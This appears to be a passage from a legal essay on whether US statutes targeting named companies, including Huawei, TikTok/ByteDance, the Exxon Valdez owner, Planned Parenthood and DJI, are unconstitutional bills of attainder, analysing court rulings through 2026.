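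A better answer may be that the government had little Huawei equipment to remove. According to one of the dropped findings, the Deputy Secretary of Defense told a House committee in 2015 that he did not believe the Pentagon had any Huawei systems. Other agencies may also have had few. But if so, the ban must have cost Huawei more through its effect on contractors than through lost sales to the government.

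### Pressure on private customers

Huawei compared section 889 to the laws that had barred people from their professions. Mazzant accepted that companies seeking federal contracts might stop buying its equipment and that other customers might do the same. He called this an indirect effect, which does not count toward an employment bar because the laws in *Cummings*, *Garland*, *Lovett* and *Brown* had all excluded their targets directly. Huawei could still sell to every other American customer and in 169 other countries and regions.

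H2O's *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States*, a chapter in an online casebook for law students, asks who Huawei could "realistically" sell to after it lost. The American subsidiary supplied 85 telephone and wireless carriers, along with schools and other businesses. Customers that wanted federal contracts had to choose between the government and Huawei, even if the equipment was unrelated to their government work. Lawfare's *Huawei Technologies v. U.S* quotes the company as calling this "an extraordinary example of overbreadth."

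Congress made leaving Huawei a legal condition of doing business with the government, so "indirect" is not a good description of this effect. The effect would be indirect if customers left because Congress had damaged Huawei's reputation. In applying the functional test, Mazzant himself listed the loss of contractors' business among the burdens that section 889 imposed. He also borrowed the Kaspersky case's comparison with a customer who takes his business elsewhere, but such a customer does not normally forbid his other suppliers to deal with the company he has left.

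The question should therefore have been whether the greater burden served a security purpose. A few days after Huawei sued, the Congressional Research Service wrote that Huawei's ban was harsher than Kaspersky's, but that the difference might not matter because a broader law might reflect a greater danger. There was some evidence of a greater danger. The Director of National Intelligence had reported that most detected Chinese cyber operations against private American industry targeted defense contractors with security clearances, or technology and communications firms that served governments and businesses.

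This justifies the rule for a company that keeps military secrets on its network, but it hardly justifies the rule for one that sells the government office chairs. Mulligan and Linebaugh report that members of Congress and outside observers debated whether to narrow the rule. But Congress could reasonably prefer one rule to sorting thousands of contractors by how sensitive their work is. Huawei would probably have lost even if the judge had counted its lost private sales in full.

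### Banishment

Huawei also argued that Congress was trying to drive it out of the United States. Mazzant quoted an earlier ruling that banishment usually involves losing citizenship and often destroys a person's "social, cultural, and political existence." Huawei had not lost citizenship and could still do business with anyone in the United States except the federal government.

If the first reason were the only one, Congress could never banish a company, because a company has no citizenship of the kind a person can lose. The second reason is better. Section 889 made it harder for Huawei to keep some American customers, but it did not close the company's Texas headquarters or stop it from selling to private customers. A law that shut a foreign company out of the whole country would be much closer to banishment.

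### The senators' "death penalty"

Huawei had more hostile statements to quote than Kaspersky. One senator, Tom Cotton of Arkansas according to Just Security's *The Hidden Issue in Huawei's Suit Against the United States*, said "the only fitting punishment" was the "death penalty," by which he meant putting the company out of business in the United States. Others wanted to "bring the hammer down" on Huawei and ZTE, or said Huawei should not be allowed to operate in the country.

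Mazzant called these comments "concerning" but gave several reasons for discounting them. A few senators do not speak for Congress, which had been receiving reports about the security risk since 2010. Congress had found the men in *Lovett* guilty, but it had made no such finding about Huawei. Above all, the senators wanted Huawei out of the country, while section 889 did not even ban all of its products from federal agencies.

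The last reason is the most convincing. When a legislator calls for a harsh penalty and the legislature passes something milder, his speech is poor evidence of what the others wanted. It is still some evidence, since members who want to destroy a company may vote for a partial ban as a first step. In the Con Ed case, the sponsor promised to punish the company, and the charge had no explanation other than punishment. The statements Huawei quoted would have mattered more if the contractor rule had lacked a believable security purpose.

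### Is the ban permanent?

Huawei called section 889 a permanent exclusion. Mazzant disagreed, first because he considered the NDAA "a yearly appropriations law" that Congress reexamines every year. That description is wrong, or at least misleading. The NDAA authorizes spending and sets policy, while separate laws appropriate the money. Congress does pass a new NDAA every year (the act for fiscal year 2026 was the 65th, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee), but the old provisions do not lapse when it does. Section 889 was part of the act for fiscal year 2019, and its contractor and grant bans did not begin until August 2020, more than ten months after that fiscal year ended.

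The ban on ACORN's grants was temporary because it would have ended if Congress had not kept renewing it, whereas section 889 bans Huawei until Congress changes the law. Huawei can lobby Congress to amend the law each year, but a legislature can always repeal an attainder, and that power has never made one lawful.

The judge's other reason was that the Director of National Intelligence may waive the ban if a waiver serves national security. Mazzant suggested that this could happen if the threat from Huawei subsided. Section 889 allows that, but it neither requires the Director to act nor gives Huawei a way to apply. Huawei objected in its complaint that the ban would remain even if officials established that the company had no connection to the Chinese government. An agency head can also grant a waiver, but only once, for up to two years after the ban takes effect, and only to a company that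 submits a plan for getting rid of the equipment, so this waiver gives Huawei's customers time to replace it.

A waiver at an official's discretion is weak evidence that a ban is temporary. The students in the draft registration case could end their burden by registering, whereas Huawei depends on an official to act. In *Lovett*, the Supreme Court treated the men's exclusion as permanent even though they could have been reappointed. It would have been better to admit that section 889 has no expiry date and ask whether the danger was temporary. The mistake of relying on the waiver probably didn't change the outcome, since the Kaspersky ban survived with neither an expiry date nor a waiver.

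### Should Congress be able to name one company at all?

Before the ruling, Evan Zoldan, a law professor at the University of Toledo, wrote in Just Security that Huawei's attainder claim was a long shot, but that courts should be suspicious of laws aimed at one target even when they do not punish. By his account, state legislatures passed many special laws after independence that confiscated property, transferred land between owners or exempted favored people from ordinary rules, and the disorder that followed turned the framers against such laws. He read several clauses of the Constitution, including the bans on attainders and uncompensated takings, as expressions of this distrust.

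The history is a good reason to examine such laws carefully, but the Supreme Court has not accepted that laws must be general. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), it called that assumption "flawed" and upheld a statute about the assets of Iran's central bank that applied only to particular pending cases. Zoldan concedes in *Targeting TikTok* (2024) that a general law would be illogical when a problem has a single source, and that courts are unlikely to stop Congress from treating countries differently in foreign affairs. If naming a target were enough to void a law, the punishment element would also be unnecessary, and Nixon would have won his challenge.

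A narrower criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Congress had created a process for judging other Chinese companies and could have put Huawei through it. Mazzant said Congress may deal with the most urgent threat itself and leave the rest for later. He added that Huawei had not shown how better procedures would have changed the outcome. Huawei had also proposed security testing of its equipment, but the House committee had concluded in its 2012 report that testing might create a "false sense of security." Huawei called the report outdated but gave the judge no evidence that testing had improved.

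### Due process and what followed

Mazzant rejected Huawei's due process claim more quickly. The company said that Congress had singled it out and interfered with its contracts and its freedom to bid for work. Mazzant replied that a law is not presumed invalid because it is specific, and that a challenger to an economic law must show that the law is arbitrary and irrational, which Huawei had not tried to do. He considered the harm to Huawei's private contracts incidental and called federal contracting a privilege, not a constitutional right. He said almost nothing in this part of the opinion about Huawei's complaint that it had never had a hearing.

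Huawei apparently did not appeal, although a spokesman said it would "continue to consider further legal options," the South China Morning Post reported. The news coverage listed on Law360's *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America* page ends with the ruling, and Mulligan and Linebaugh mentioned no appeal when they described the case a year later.

Huawei also challenged a separate FCC rule that barred telephone companies from spending federal subsidies on equipment from suppliers the agency considered security threats. This time Huawei could submit comments before the FCC made its designation final, and it could ask for reconsideration. The FCC designated it anyway in June 2020. In *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. FCC* (2021), Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan of the Fifth Circuit rejected the company's challenge to the rule. This gives some support to the view that a hearing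 would not have saved Huawei from section 889. However, the FCC had said that it might rely on Congress's own findings, so its judgment was not entirely independent.

Section 889 has no expiry date and appears to remain in force in 2026. Congress built on it in a 2020 act that requires the FCC to publish a list of equipment that threatens national security and makes section 889 one of the grounds for listing equipment. The act also bars the use of FCC subsidies to buy or maintain anything listed.

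## Does forcing a named company to sell its business punish it?

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that forcing a named company to sell its business does not punish it, at least when the owner can find a buyer and keep the proceeds. Congress had told ByteDance, the Chinese technology group that owned TikTok, to sell the app's American business or see it shut down. The attainder ruling takes up about four pages of an opinion mostly about free speech, and its result is easier to defend than some of its reasoning.

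### Sell or shut down

TikTok shows each user a continuous series of short videos, chosen by a recommendation algorithm that ByteDance develops partly in China. About 170 million Americans used the app each month. American officials feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over data about those users, or could secretly change which videos they saw.

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American service and separately prohibited certain transactions with the company. Two courts blocked the prohibition because it exceeded his statutory powers. ByteDance also challenged the sale order. In February 2021 the D.C. Circuit paused that case at both sides' request so that the company and the Biden administration could negotiate. By August 2022 TikTok had offered to place Americans' personal data with a separate subsidiary, let the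 software company Oracle inspect its source code, and give the government power to shut the app down in some circumstances. The administration refused because some data would still have gone to China, and officials doubted that ByteDance would comply in good faith or that they could catch it if it did not. The *Brief of Petitioners TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd* (2024) puts the cost of the measures the companies adopted anyway at $2 billion.

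Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act as part of a larger spending package, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024. The Act bars app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States. Companies that do so face heavy fines. The Act does not directly forbid ByteDance to run an app or Americans to use one.

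Congress put the apps of ByteDance and TikTok into that category by name, along with those of certain subsidiaries and successors. Any other company must be under the control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, for which a 20 percent stake held from one of those countries is enough, and must run an app on which more than a million people a month can post and view content. The President must also publish a notice, report to Congress on the danger, and determine that the company is a significant threat to national security. Congress exempted companies that run an app mainly for product, business or travel reviews.

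The ban on TikTok was to begin after 270 days, on January 19, 2025, though the President could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture," a sale that the President determined would end Chinese control of the American business and any working relationship between that business and ByteDance. The two companies could not cooperate on the algorithm or agree to share data. A qualified divestiture after the deadline would end the ban.

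### Sale, confiscation or a change of business

The Act sent all challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote the opinion, and the other two judges joined his ruling on attainder. He found that the Act was specific because it named its targets, and he assumed that the clause protects companies, so the remaining question was whether the Act imposed punishment.

TikTok argued that the Act resembled two old penalties under the historical test. It compared the Act to confiscation because ByteDance had to give up its property or let it become worthless, and to a bar on an occupation because the companies could no longer carry on their chosen business. Ginsburg replied that Congress had required "a sale, not a confiscation." He dismissed the occupation argument in one sentence, citing the Kaspersky decision on the differences between companies and people.

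Ginsburg thought the Act was closer to a line-of-business restriction, such as the rule that kept the Bell telephone companies out of long-distance service. The same court had upheld that rule, saying that a restriction is not a traditional punishment if the law "leaves open perpetually" a way to overcome it. Ginsburg gave this point great weight. TikTok could carry out a sale and return to the American market at any time, so he believed the earlier decision "all but forecloses" its argument.

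The comparison is reasonable. Congress objected to the combination of an owner subject to Chinese law and a social network with many American users, and it can break up a risky combination without blaming anyone. Congress has long limited foreign control of broadcasters, and the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok v. Garland* (2024) reports that Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan cited that history in his separate opinion on free speech. Few people would say those limits punish foreigners.

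But Ginsburg's argument about escape depends partly on his choice of words. Early in the opinion he said he would generally use "TikTok" to mean all the ByteDance companies together, but a sale would let only the app return to the American market, not its old owner. A student who registered for the draft got his own financial aid back, and a Bell company that met the conditions could sell long-distance service itself. ByteDance could lift the ban only by selling the business to somebody else, so the sale was itself the burden. Nor could ByteDance start again with another product, because the Act covers every app it operates, including the video editor CapCut.

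The option to sell is better evidence that the Act was not a confiscation. When a Revolutionary legislature seized a man's estate, the state took the proceeds. Congress let ByteDance look for a buyer, negotiate the terms and keep the proceeds. Congress did not guarantee ByteDance a fair price, although it had guaranteed Nixon one, and a seller with a deadline is in a weak bargaining position. Still, if Congress had wanted to ruin ByteDance, it would have had little reason to let the company collect billions of dollars from a buyer.

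The Act needed this feature more than the procurement bans did. With those bans the government was declining to buy a product, while here Congress was stopping private companies from supplying an app to private users and deciding who could own the business. Ginsburg cited the Kaspersky decision repeatedly without mentioning that the burden in that case was much lighter.

### Was TikTok different enough?

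Ginsburg needed only one paragraph for the functional test because he had already held that the Act would survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in free speech law. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it as well. He reasoned that a law that meets this standard "obviously" passes the functional test, which does not require the law to fit its purpose as closely.

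This shortcut is mostly sound. When Ginsburg applied strict scrutiny, he considered TikTok's proposed agreement and several other alternatives, and found that none would protect Americans' data and prevent secret manipulation as well as a sale. But strict scrutiny measures a law's burden on speech. A new owner could show Americans exactly the same videos, so that burden might be small even if the old owner lost a great deal of money. Under the functional test, a court should also weigh the owner's loss, which Ginsburg did not do separately. He relied instead on a contrast between a "forward-looking prophylactic" purpose and a punitive one, which is hard to reconcile with *Brown*, as it was in Kaspersky's case.

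TikTok's best argument came from *Foretich*, a case about a law that changed the custody rules for one father. The company asked why Congress needed a special rule for TikTok when it evidently thought its general procedure was good enough for every other dangerous app, including those the President found to be a serious threat.

Ginsburg dealt with this mainly when he rejected TikTok's equal protection claim. He reasoned that naming TikTok let Congress act quickly on a risk that officials had studied for years, while leaving the general procedure for risks that might appear later. He added that TikTok had received more process than other companies would, since it had negotiated at length with the executive branch and "received individualized consideration by the Congress." It is strange to count that consideration in the law's favor, because the attainder clause was meant to prevent it.

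A better answer to the *Foretich* argument is that the President can use the general procedure to force another company to make the same choice between a sale and a ban. Congress therefore gave TikTok a different procedure from other companies, whereas it had given Foretich a different result from every other parent.

TikTok also listed dangers that Congress had ignored. A shopping app can collect a lot of data without letting users post. The state media outlets Russia Today and Xinhua have their own English-language apps. A hostile company could escape the general procedure by launching a travel review app. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) answered that an app where people only view content does not hold the same kinds of data or offer the same scope for hidden manipulation. That explains the first two gaps fairly well. The exemption for review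 apps is harder to defend, but it is a flaw in how Congress treated other companies and does not make the worry about TikTok less believable.

The evidence was somewhat stronger than in Kaspersky's case, which ended before either side could test the facts. Here both sides filed sworn statements, and Ginsburg found no genuine dispute about any essential fact. The government also submitted classified material, but he said he relied only on the public record.

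### What members of Congress said

Ginsburg wrote that the motivational test "hardly merits discussion." He repeated that a few isolated statements are not enough and that TikTok "does not come close" to showing unmistakable evidence of a wish to punish. He quoted no members of Congress in this part of the opinion.

Matthew Steilen, who teaches constitutional law and legal history at the University at Buffalo, collected many hostile remarks about TikTok in his *Brief Amicus Curiae of Professor Matthew Steilen in Support of Petitioners* (2024). One congressman said that TikTok's chief executive had lied under oath about Chinese access to data. On the morning of a committee vote, the app urged users to call Congress, and children flooded the offices with calls. A congresswoman said that this "gross stunt proved our point." Steilen saw a desire for retribution in such comments.

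These members sound angrier than Senator Shaheen did about Kaspersky, and there were more of them. The court should have explained why their remarks did not matter, though the remarks probably would not have changed the result, because most of them also bear on the security risk. The alternative to a sale was to trust TikTok's promises about data, and a legislator who believes that a company has lied to Congress has a good reason not to trust its promises. The message to users alarmed members because it showed how quickly the app could mobilize Americans, which is also a security concern. None of the remarks is as damaging as the sponsor's promise to punish Con Ed.

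### The takings claim

TikTok also argued that the Act took its property without compensation. It relied only on the rule that a regulation is automatically a taking if it leaves the owner no economically beneficial use of the property. Ginsburg found no total loss, since ByteDance could sell the American business or spin off TikTok worldwide. Even without the algorithm, it could sell the rest of the code, the brand, the goodwill and the large user base. TikTok said a sale was impractical, but the main obstacle appeared to be China's export controls, and Ginsburg refused to let a foreign adversary make an American law unconstitutional by blocking compliance with it. He did not decide whether an owner who sells at a low price under a legal deadline could win compensation under the more flexible test that courts apply to most regulations, because TikTok had not made that argument.

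### Steilen's history

Steilen argued more broadly that Congress had done what the Revolutionary legislatures did. Those legislatures used attainders mainly against people they considered a threat to security, often because ordinary courts seemed too slow. If a security purpose were enough to keep a law from being a bill of attainder, he wrote, none of the historical examples would be one.

One of his examples was a bill that Thomas Jefferson drafted in Virginia in 1778 against Josiah Philips, whose loyalist gang had murdered a militia captain. Under the bill, Philips would be guilty of treason and face death unless he surrendered within a month and stood trial. The legislature passed it in three days. The emergency turned out to be exaggerated, because the authorities caught Philips by ordinary means before the bill was published. They charged him with robbery instead of treason.

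Pennsylvania's attainder was structured more like the 2024 Act. The legislature named several traitors, declared their property forfeit unless they surrendered for trial, and let the state's executive council add other names. Together they attainted about 500 people. In the 2024 Act, Congress named ByteDance and TikTok and let the President add other companies.

Steilen used these bills to argue that an option to sell does not save the law. Many old attainders were conditional, so a law is not proven harmless because its target can avoid the penalty. He also thought that ByteDance could not really avoid it. Even at a fair price, it would lose a particular property and a particular trade, and TikTok expected to have to accept an "enormous discount." He compared ByteDance's position to that of the loyalists named in New York's Confiscation Act of 1779, which seized their estates and banished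 them without offering them a trial. John Jay, who had proposed the state constitution's language allowing wartime attainders, wrote that if the reports of the act were accurate, New York was "disgraced by injustice."

Ginsburg did not discuss any of this history, which weakens parts of his opinion. Virginia's bill was forward-looking too. The old conditional attainders also gave their targets the chance of a trial on whether the accusation was true, which ByteDance never had. ByteDance could challenge the Act in court, but it could not keep TikTok by persuading a judge that China did not control it.

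The history helps TikTok much less on the nature of the penalty. Virginia threatened Philips with death, and the other two states took people's estates without paying for them. Seizing a loyalist's farm hurt him and raised money, but the farm had not made him dangerous. Congress feared ByteDance's control of TikTok, so a sale removed the danger and left ByteDance with the proceeds. Steilen also overstated his case when he wrote that the Act labels the two companies "foreign adversaries." The Act uses that term only for four countries and describes the companies' apps as controlled by one of them. That description is still unflattering, but it concerns a relationship and does not accuse the company of disloyalty.

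### Check's defense of a ban

Terence Check argued the other side in *Are TikTok “Bans” a Bill of Attainder?*, published in a Tulane University law journal. Check, a lawyer at the federal cybersecurity agency writing in a personal capacity, finished the article before Congress passed the Act. He considered an outright nationwide ban on TikTok. He conceded that such a law "looks most like a bill of attainder" because it would reach far beyond the government's own devices, but he thought it would survive a challenge.

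Check gave several reasons for setting aside *Cummings* and *Lovett*. Both came before the Supreme Court settled on its three tests, and both protected American citizens, not a foreign company. He also thought that the danger from TikTok was current, whereas in the older cases "the storm had passed" or the danger had never been great. Finally, he compared a TikTok ban to ordinary limits on trade, such as sanctions on terrorists or a dry county's refusal to let a distiller sell liquor.

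The argument about danger is weak, because the legislators in both earlier cases also thought they faced a real threat. Congress cut off Lovett's pay in 1943, during a world war, and Missouri adopted its oath in the year the Civil War ended. Congress had a better case against TikTok because it could explain how the app's ownership created the risk. A priest's sympathies and a civil servant's politics had little to do with their work. The dry county is not a close comparison either, because it turns away every distiller rather than naming one.

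Check also suggested that even a punitive law might not be an attainder if the target can challenge it in court. That cannot be right, because Lovett sued and won in the Supreme Court. If being able to sue kept a law from being an attainder, he would have lost. A court that reviews a statute decides whether Congress had the power to pass it and does not try the target for wrongdoing.

The D.C. Circuit agreed with Check's conclusion and, like him, relied heavily on the Kaspersky decision. But its ruling against TikTok did not rest on the owner being foreign, and it did not say Congress could have banned the app outright. Ginsburg returned to the option to sell in almost every part of his historical analysis. Without that option, he would have had no answer to the claim of confiscation, and his comparison with the Bell companies would have been much weaker. The decision is therefore weak support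 for the kind of law Check was defending.

### The Supreme Court and the sale

TikTok asked the Supreme Court to stop the Act from taking effect. The justices agreed to hear only the First Amendment challenge, and they upheld the Act on January 17, 2025, in an unsigned opinion, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. They applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test than the one Ginsburg had used, and found that the concern about data collection was enough to justify the law. They stressed "the inherent narrowness" of the decision. They did not rule on attainder, so the D.C. Circuit's decision on that claim stands, but no other circuit has to follow it.

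As the justices noted, the government did not dispute that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible, so the Act amounted to a ban, at least at first. That makes the option to sell look less generous, but Ginsburg's reasoning still holds because ByteDance could sell after the deadline. If no sale had ever been possible, the option would have been worthless, and TikTok's comparison with confiscation would have been much stronger.

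A sale turned out to be possible. The app went dark and came back so quickly that many users hardly noticed, according to Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). President Trump, who returned to office that week, repeatedly postponed enforcement. NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported that the company signed an agreement in December 2025 to set up an American joint venture. The Chinese government approved the deal, according to Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025). That approval removed the obstacle that Ginsburg had blamed on China. In January 2026, a group of investors including Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake took control, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026).

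ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the business, just under the Act's 20 percent threshold, and Americans went on using the same app, according to *Bytedance stories*, a collection of posts by Masnick, Bode and Gellis on the technology blog Techdirt. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that TikTok was no longer a national security threat. The White House then lifted its ban on using the app on federal devices, citing the new ownership, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026). Masnick objected that a separate law still bans TikTok from those devices by name.

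The outcome somewhat supports the D.C. Circuit's view that Congress cared about who controlled TikTok. Once control changed, the government stopped treating the app as a threat, even though ByteDance still owns almost a fifth of the business. It is less clear how freely ByteDance chose its buyers, because no sale could satisfy the Act without the President's approval. Masnick, a critic, wrote that Trump had in effect given a controlling stake to his friends.

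## What if the law describes the company without naming it, or lets an agency choose?

Congress cannot avoid the bill of attainder clause just by leaving a company's name out of a statute, because a close enough description also identifies the company. It can reduce the risk much more by writing a general standard and letting an agency decide who meets it. The clause generally does not apply when the executive branch acts on its own, so the company has to rely on other rights.

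### The law about the *Exxon Valdez*

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. One section barred tankers from the Sound if they had spilled more than a million gallons after March 22, 1989, a date just before the accident. SeaRiver, the successor to Exxon's shipping company, argued that the section was a bill of attainder.

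In *SeaRiver Maritime Financial Holdings Inc. v. Mineta* (2002), Judge Richard Paez of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, called specificity a close question but decided it in SeaRiver's favor. Congress had used general words, and the ban would also apply to any tanker that had a large spill in the future. But when the Act passed, it covered only about ten ships, and all except the *Exxon Valdez* worked in other regions. SeaRiver also could not escape the description, because it could not undo the spill. The former Confederates who could not take the test oaths were in a similar position.

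The trial judge reasoned that the clause protects persons, and this law singled out a ship. Paez agreed that a law aimed only at an object is not an attainder. The Ninth Circuit had earlier upheld a California restriction on assault weapons that listed guns by manufacturer, because the legislature was worried about the guns themselves. But SeaRiver had owned the tanker throughout, and Congress had discussed the tanker's small, tired crew as well as the vessel, so Paez concluded that Congress had used the ship at least partly to reach its owners. By the same reasoning, a statute about one well-known AI model could count as a statute about its developer.

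SeaRiver still lost, because Paez did not think the ban was a punishment. The company went on carrying oil through the Sound in other ships, so Congress had not shut it out of its business. Nor had Congress banished it, since banishment applies to people, not tankers. Under the functional test, Paez accepted that Congress wanted to prevent another spill in a sensitive place. SeaRiver objected that the crew, not the ship, had caused the accident. Paez answered that the ship might have a defect or lasting damage, or its operators might be careless, and that Congress did not have to determine which.

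These reasons are fairly weak. If Congress was worried about careless operators, it made little sense to let the same company keep sailing other tankers through the Sound. The worry about damage was more reasonable when Congress acted, because the repaired ship did not pass its Coast Guard inspections until 11 days after the President signed the Act. But the ban continued after the ship passed. The result is easier to defend on the ground that Congress imposed only a small burden by keeping one ship out of one body of water. A court should need less persuading about a law's purpose when the burden is light.

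The legislative record did not help SeaRiver. Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska had apparently added the section while the House and Senate were reconciling their bills, and nobody explained it. Paez held this silence against SeaRiver because the challenger has to prove that Congress meant to punish. This approach is consistent with the later Huawei decision, but it makes a law harder to challenge when legislators say nothing than when they explain themselves badly.

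### Planned Parenthood and the four conditions

Congress wrote a more elaborate description in 2025. Section 71113 of that year's budget act, which became law on July 4, withheld payments for one year under Medicaid, the joint federal and state health insurance program for people with low incomes. The ban covered any organization that met four conditions, along with its affiliates. The organization had to be a nonprofit, work mainly in family planning and reproductive health as an "essential community provider," perform abortions outside a few exceptions, and have received more than $800,000 from Medicaid in fiscal year 2023.

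Planned Parenthood, the largest American provider of sexual and reproductive health care, has 47 member organizations, and 37 of them met these conditions. Only two other organizations did. A 2017 bill had been even more precise. Planned Parenthood's members together passed its $350 million threshold, and no other abortion provider reached it.

Planned Parenthood sued three days after the act became law. On July 21 Judge Indira Talwani, in Boston, blocked the ban for members that did not meet the conditions themselves but might count as affiliates. A week later, in *Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Kennedy*, she blocked it for all members and found that they would probably win their attainder claim.

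Talwani thought the conditions made Planned Parenthood an easily identified target. She compared the law to a bar on an occupation, because its members would have to either stop providing abortions or give up their Medicaid patients. She also thought the law was poorly suited to its stated purpose. The government said it wanted to stop Medicaid money from going to abortion providers, but the law didn't affect most of them, and federal law already kept Medicaid from paying for most abortions. Several members of Congress had said openly that they wanted to defund Planned Parenthood, and one called it "Child Abuse, Incorporated."

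The First Circuit reversed Talwani in December, in *Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Kennedy* (2025). Judge Gustavo Gelpí accepted most of her findings: that the law would hurt the organizations badly, that Congress could have drafted it better, and that some legislators had wanted to defund them. He did not decide whether the four conditions amounted to naming Planned Parenthood, because he thought the law was not a punishment.

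Gelpí reasoned that Congress has wide discretion over how it spends money, so a judge should not find a punitive purpose in a spending law unless the evidence compels it. Section 71113 set a condition that the organizations could meet by halting abortions, much as a student could qualify for federal aid by registering for the draft, and it imposed no fine for anything they had done. He wrote that the legislators' calls to defund an organization were likewise calls for a change in the future, unless the speaker linked them to some past act. Even with the existing ban on paying for abortions, he reasoned, money is fungible, and Congress could reasonably think that cutting off other payments would leave the organizations less able to perform them.

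The comparison with the students is weaker than Gelpí made it sound. He quoted the Supreme Court's remark that the student aid law left open "perpetually" the chance to qualify, but he did not discuss the fact that Congress had set October 1, 2025, as the date for deciding whether an organization provided abortions. Read literally, the statute gave a clinic less than three months to stop, and a clinic that stopped in November would have stayed ineligible for the rest of the year. A clinic also could not change how much it had received in 2023.

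He also called the punishment of past action "an intrinsic element" of a bill of attainder. This reasoning has the same difficulty as the Con Ed and Kaspersky cases, since *Brown* treated a preventive law as a punishment. His stronger reason was that Congress was setting terms for future payments, for a single year, in pursuit of a policy that many legislators sincerely held. The Second Circuit had upheld the ban on ACORN's grants for similar reasons. But federal grants were about a tenth of ACORN's income, whereas Talwani found that Medicaid provided more than a third of the members' total revenue and, for some, over three quarters of their health-service revenue. The decision therefore lets Congress put much more pressure on an obvious target than the ACORN ruling did.

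The First Circuit issued its mandate, the order that puts a decision into effect, on February 3, 2026, according to Georgetown Law's record of the case. The one-year ban expired that July. Because the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, Gelpí was predicting who would win, not giving a final judgment.

### Leaving the decision to a board

In *Communist Party v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a law widely understood to target the Communist Party. The Internal Security Act of 1950 required "Communist-action organizations" to register with the Attorney General and disclose their officers, members and finances. Members of a registered organization could not, for example, hold federal jobs or use passports.

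Congress described the organizations that had to register without naming them. They were groups that were substantially controlled by the foreign power leading the world Communist movement and that worked mainly to advance the movement's aims. The Attorney General had to bring a case before a five-member board, which would hold a hearing and decide whether the organization met the definition. The organization could then appeal to a court. The board heard evidence against the Communist Party for more than a year and ordered it to register in 1953.

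The party argued that the Act was a bill of attainder even though it didn't name the party, because its findings plainly described it. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for a majority of five, rejected the argument. He agreed that legislators can single someone out by describing past conduct, if the description serves only to identify a particular person. Paez relied on that passage in the tanker case. But Frankfurter thought the 1950 Act depended on what an organization was doing now. If the party broke with Moscow, it would no longer fit the definition. The Attorney General also had to prove his case to the board at a full hearing, and a court could check whether the evidence supported the board's findings.

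Congress named the same party and judged its members itself in the union law that the Court struck down four years later in *Brown*. In the 1950 Act, Congress wrote a definition and left others to apply it, as Warren thought the clause required.

The difference was partly a formality, because Congress knew in 1950 what the board was likely to find. But a hearing has some value even when the result is predictable. The government had to produce witnesses whom the party could question, and the Supreme Court sent the case back in 1956 because the party said that some of them had lied. Lovett had no chance to question witnesses in Congress, and neither did Kaspersky or Huawei.

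### From named companies to lists

In recent technology laws, Congress has both named companies and let agencies choose them, sometimes in the same provision. Section 889, for example, named Huawei and let the Secretary of Defense add other companies. The BIOSECURE Act moved from the first method to the second. Its sponsors wanted to stop federal agencies, and companies working for them, from using certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. The version the House passed in September 2024, which did not become law, named five: BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics.

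Congress enacted a revised version without the five names in December 2025, as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. It requires the White House Office of Management and Budget to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern." The list includes biotechnology firms that the Pentagon has already identified as Chinese military companies, and others that meet general criteria about foreign control and security risk. A company that the office selects under those criteria gets notice and can argue against its listing.

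This change makes an attainder claim harder, but perhaps not impossible. BGI was already on the Pentagon's list, so Congress knew that the revised act would still cover at least one of the companies whose names it had removed. A challenger could argue that adopting an existing list amounts to naming the companies on it. The government could reply that officials made the list under a general law, can change it, and have to defend it in court. In 2021, for example, the smartphone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to block its designation as a Chinese military company, because the Pentagon had so little evidence. Kaspersky and Huawei could not challenge the evidence against them in this way, because a court reviewing a statute asks only whether Congress had a believable purpose.

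The public objections to naming companies were mostly about fairness, and members of Congress do not appear to have cited the attainder clause as their reason for dropping the names. Representative Jim McGovern, whose Massachusetts district was to have a WuXi Biologics plant, complained that Congress was picking companies without a proper process for investigating them. The clause is meant to prevent much the same thing, so the two concerns are hard to separate. But after the Kaspersky and Huawei decisions, Congress had no pressing legal need to remove the names. The companies' lobbying and the wish for a law that could cover new suppliers probably mattered as much as any concern about the clause.

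In September 2024 the House passed a bill to put DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the drones sold in the United States, directly on the FCC's list of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC does not approve new products from companies on that list, which in effect keeps them off the American market. The NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which became law that December, still named DJI and a smaller Chinese rival, Autel Robotics, but told a national security agency to review their equipment first. If no agency finished a review within a year, the FCC had to list the equipment anyway.

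The provision delegates the decision only in part. The Communist Party did not have to register until the Attorney General had proved to the board that it fitted the definition. DJI, by contrast, would be listed if officials did nothing, and it spent much of 2025 asking for a review that no agency seemed eager to begin. A judge who followed Frankfurter's reasoning should give little weight to a review that may never take place. DJI would still have struggled to prove punishment, because Congress had a security reason much like the one in Huawei's case and people could keep flying the drones they owned. Here too, legislators do not seem to have said they added the review because of the attainder clause.

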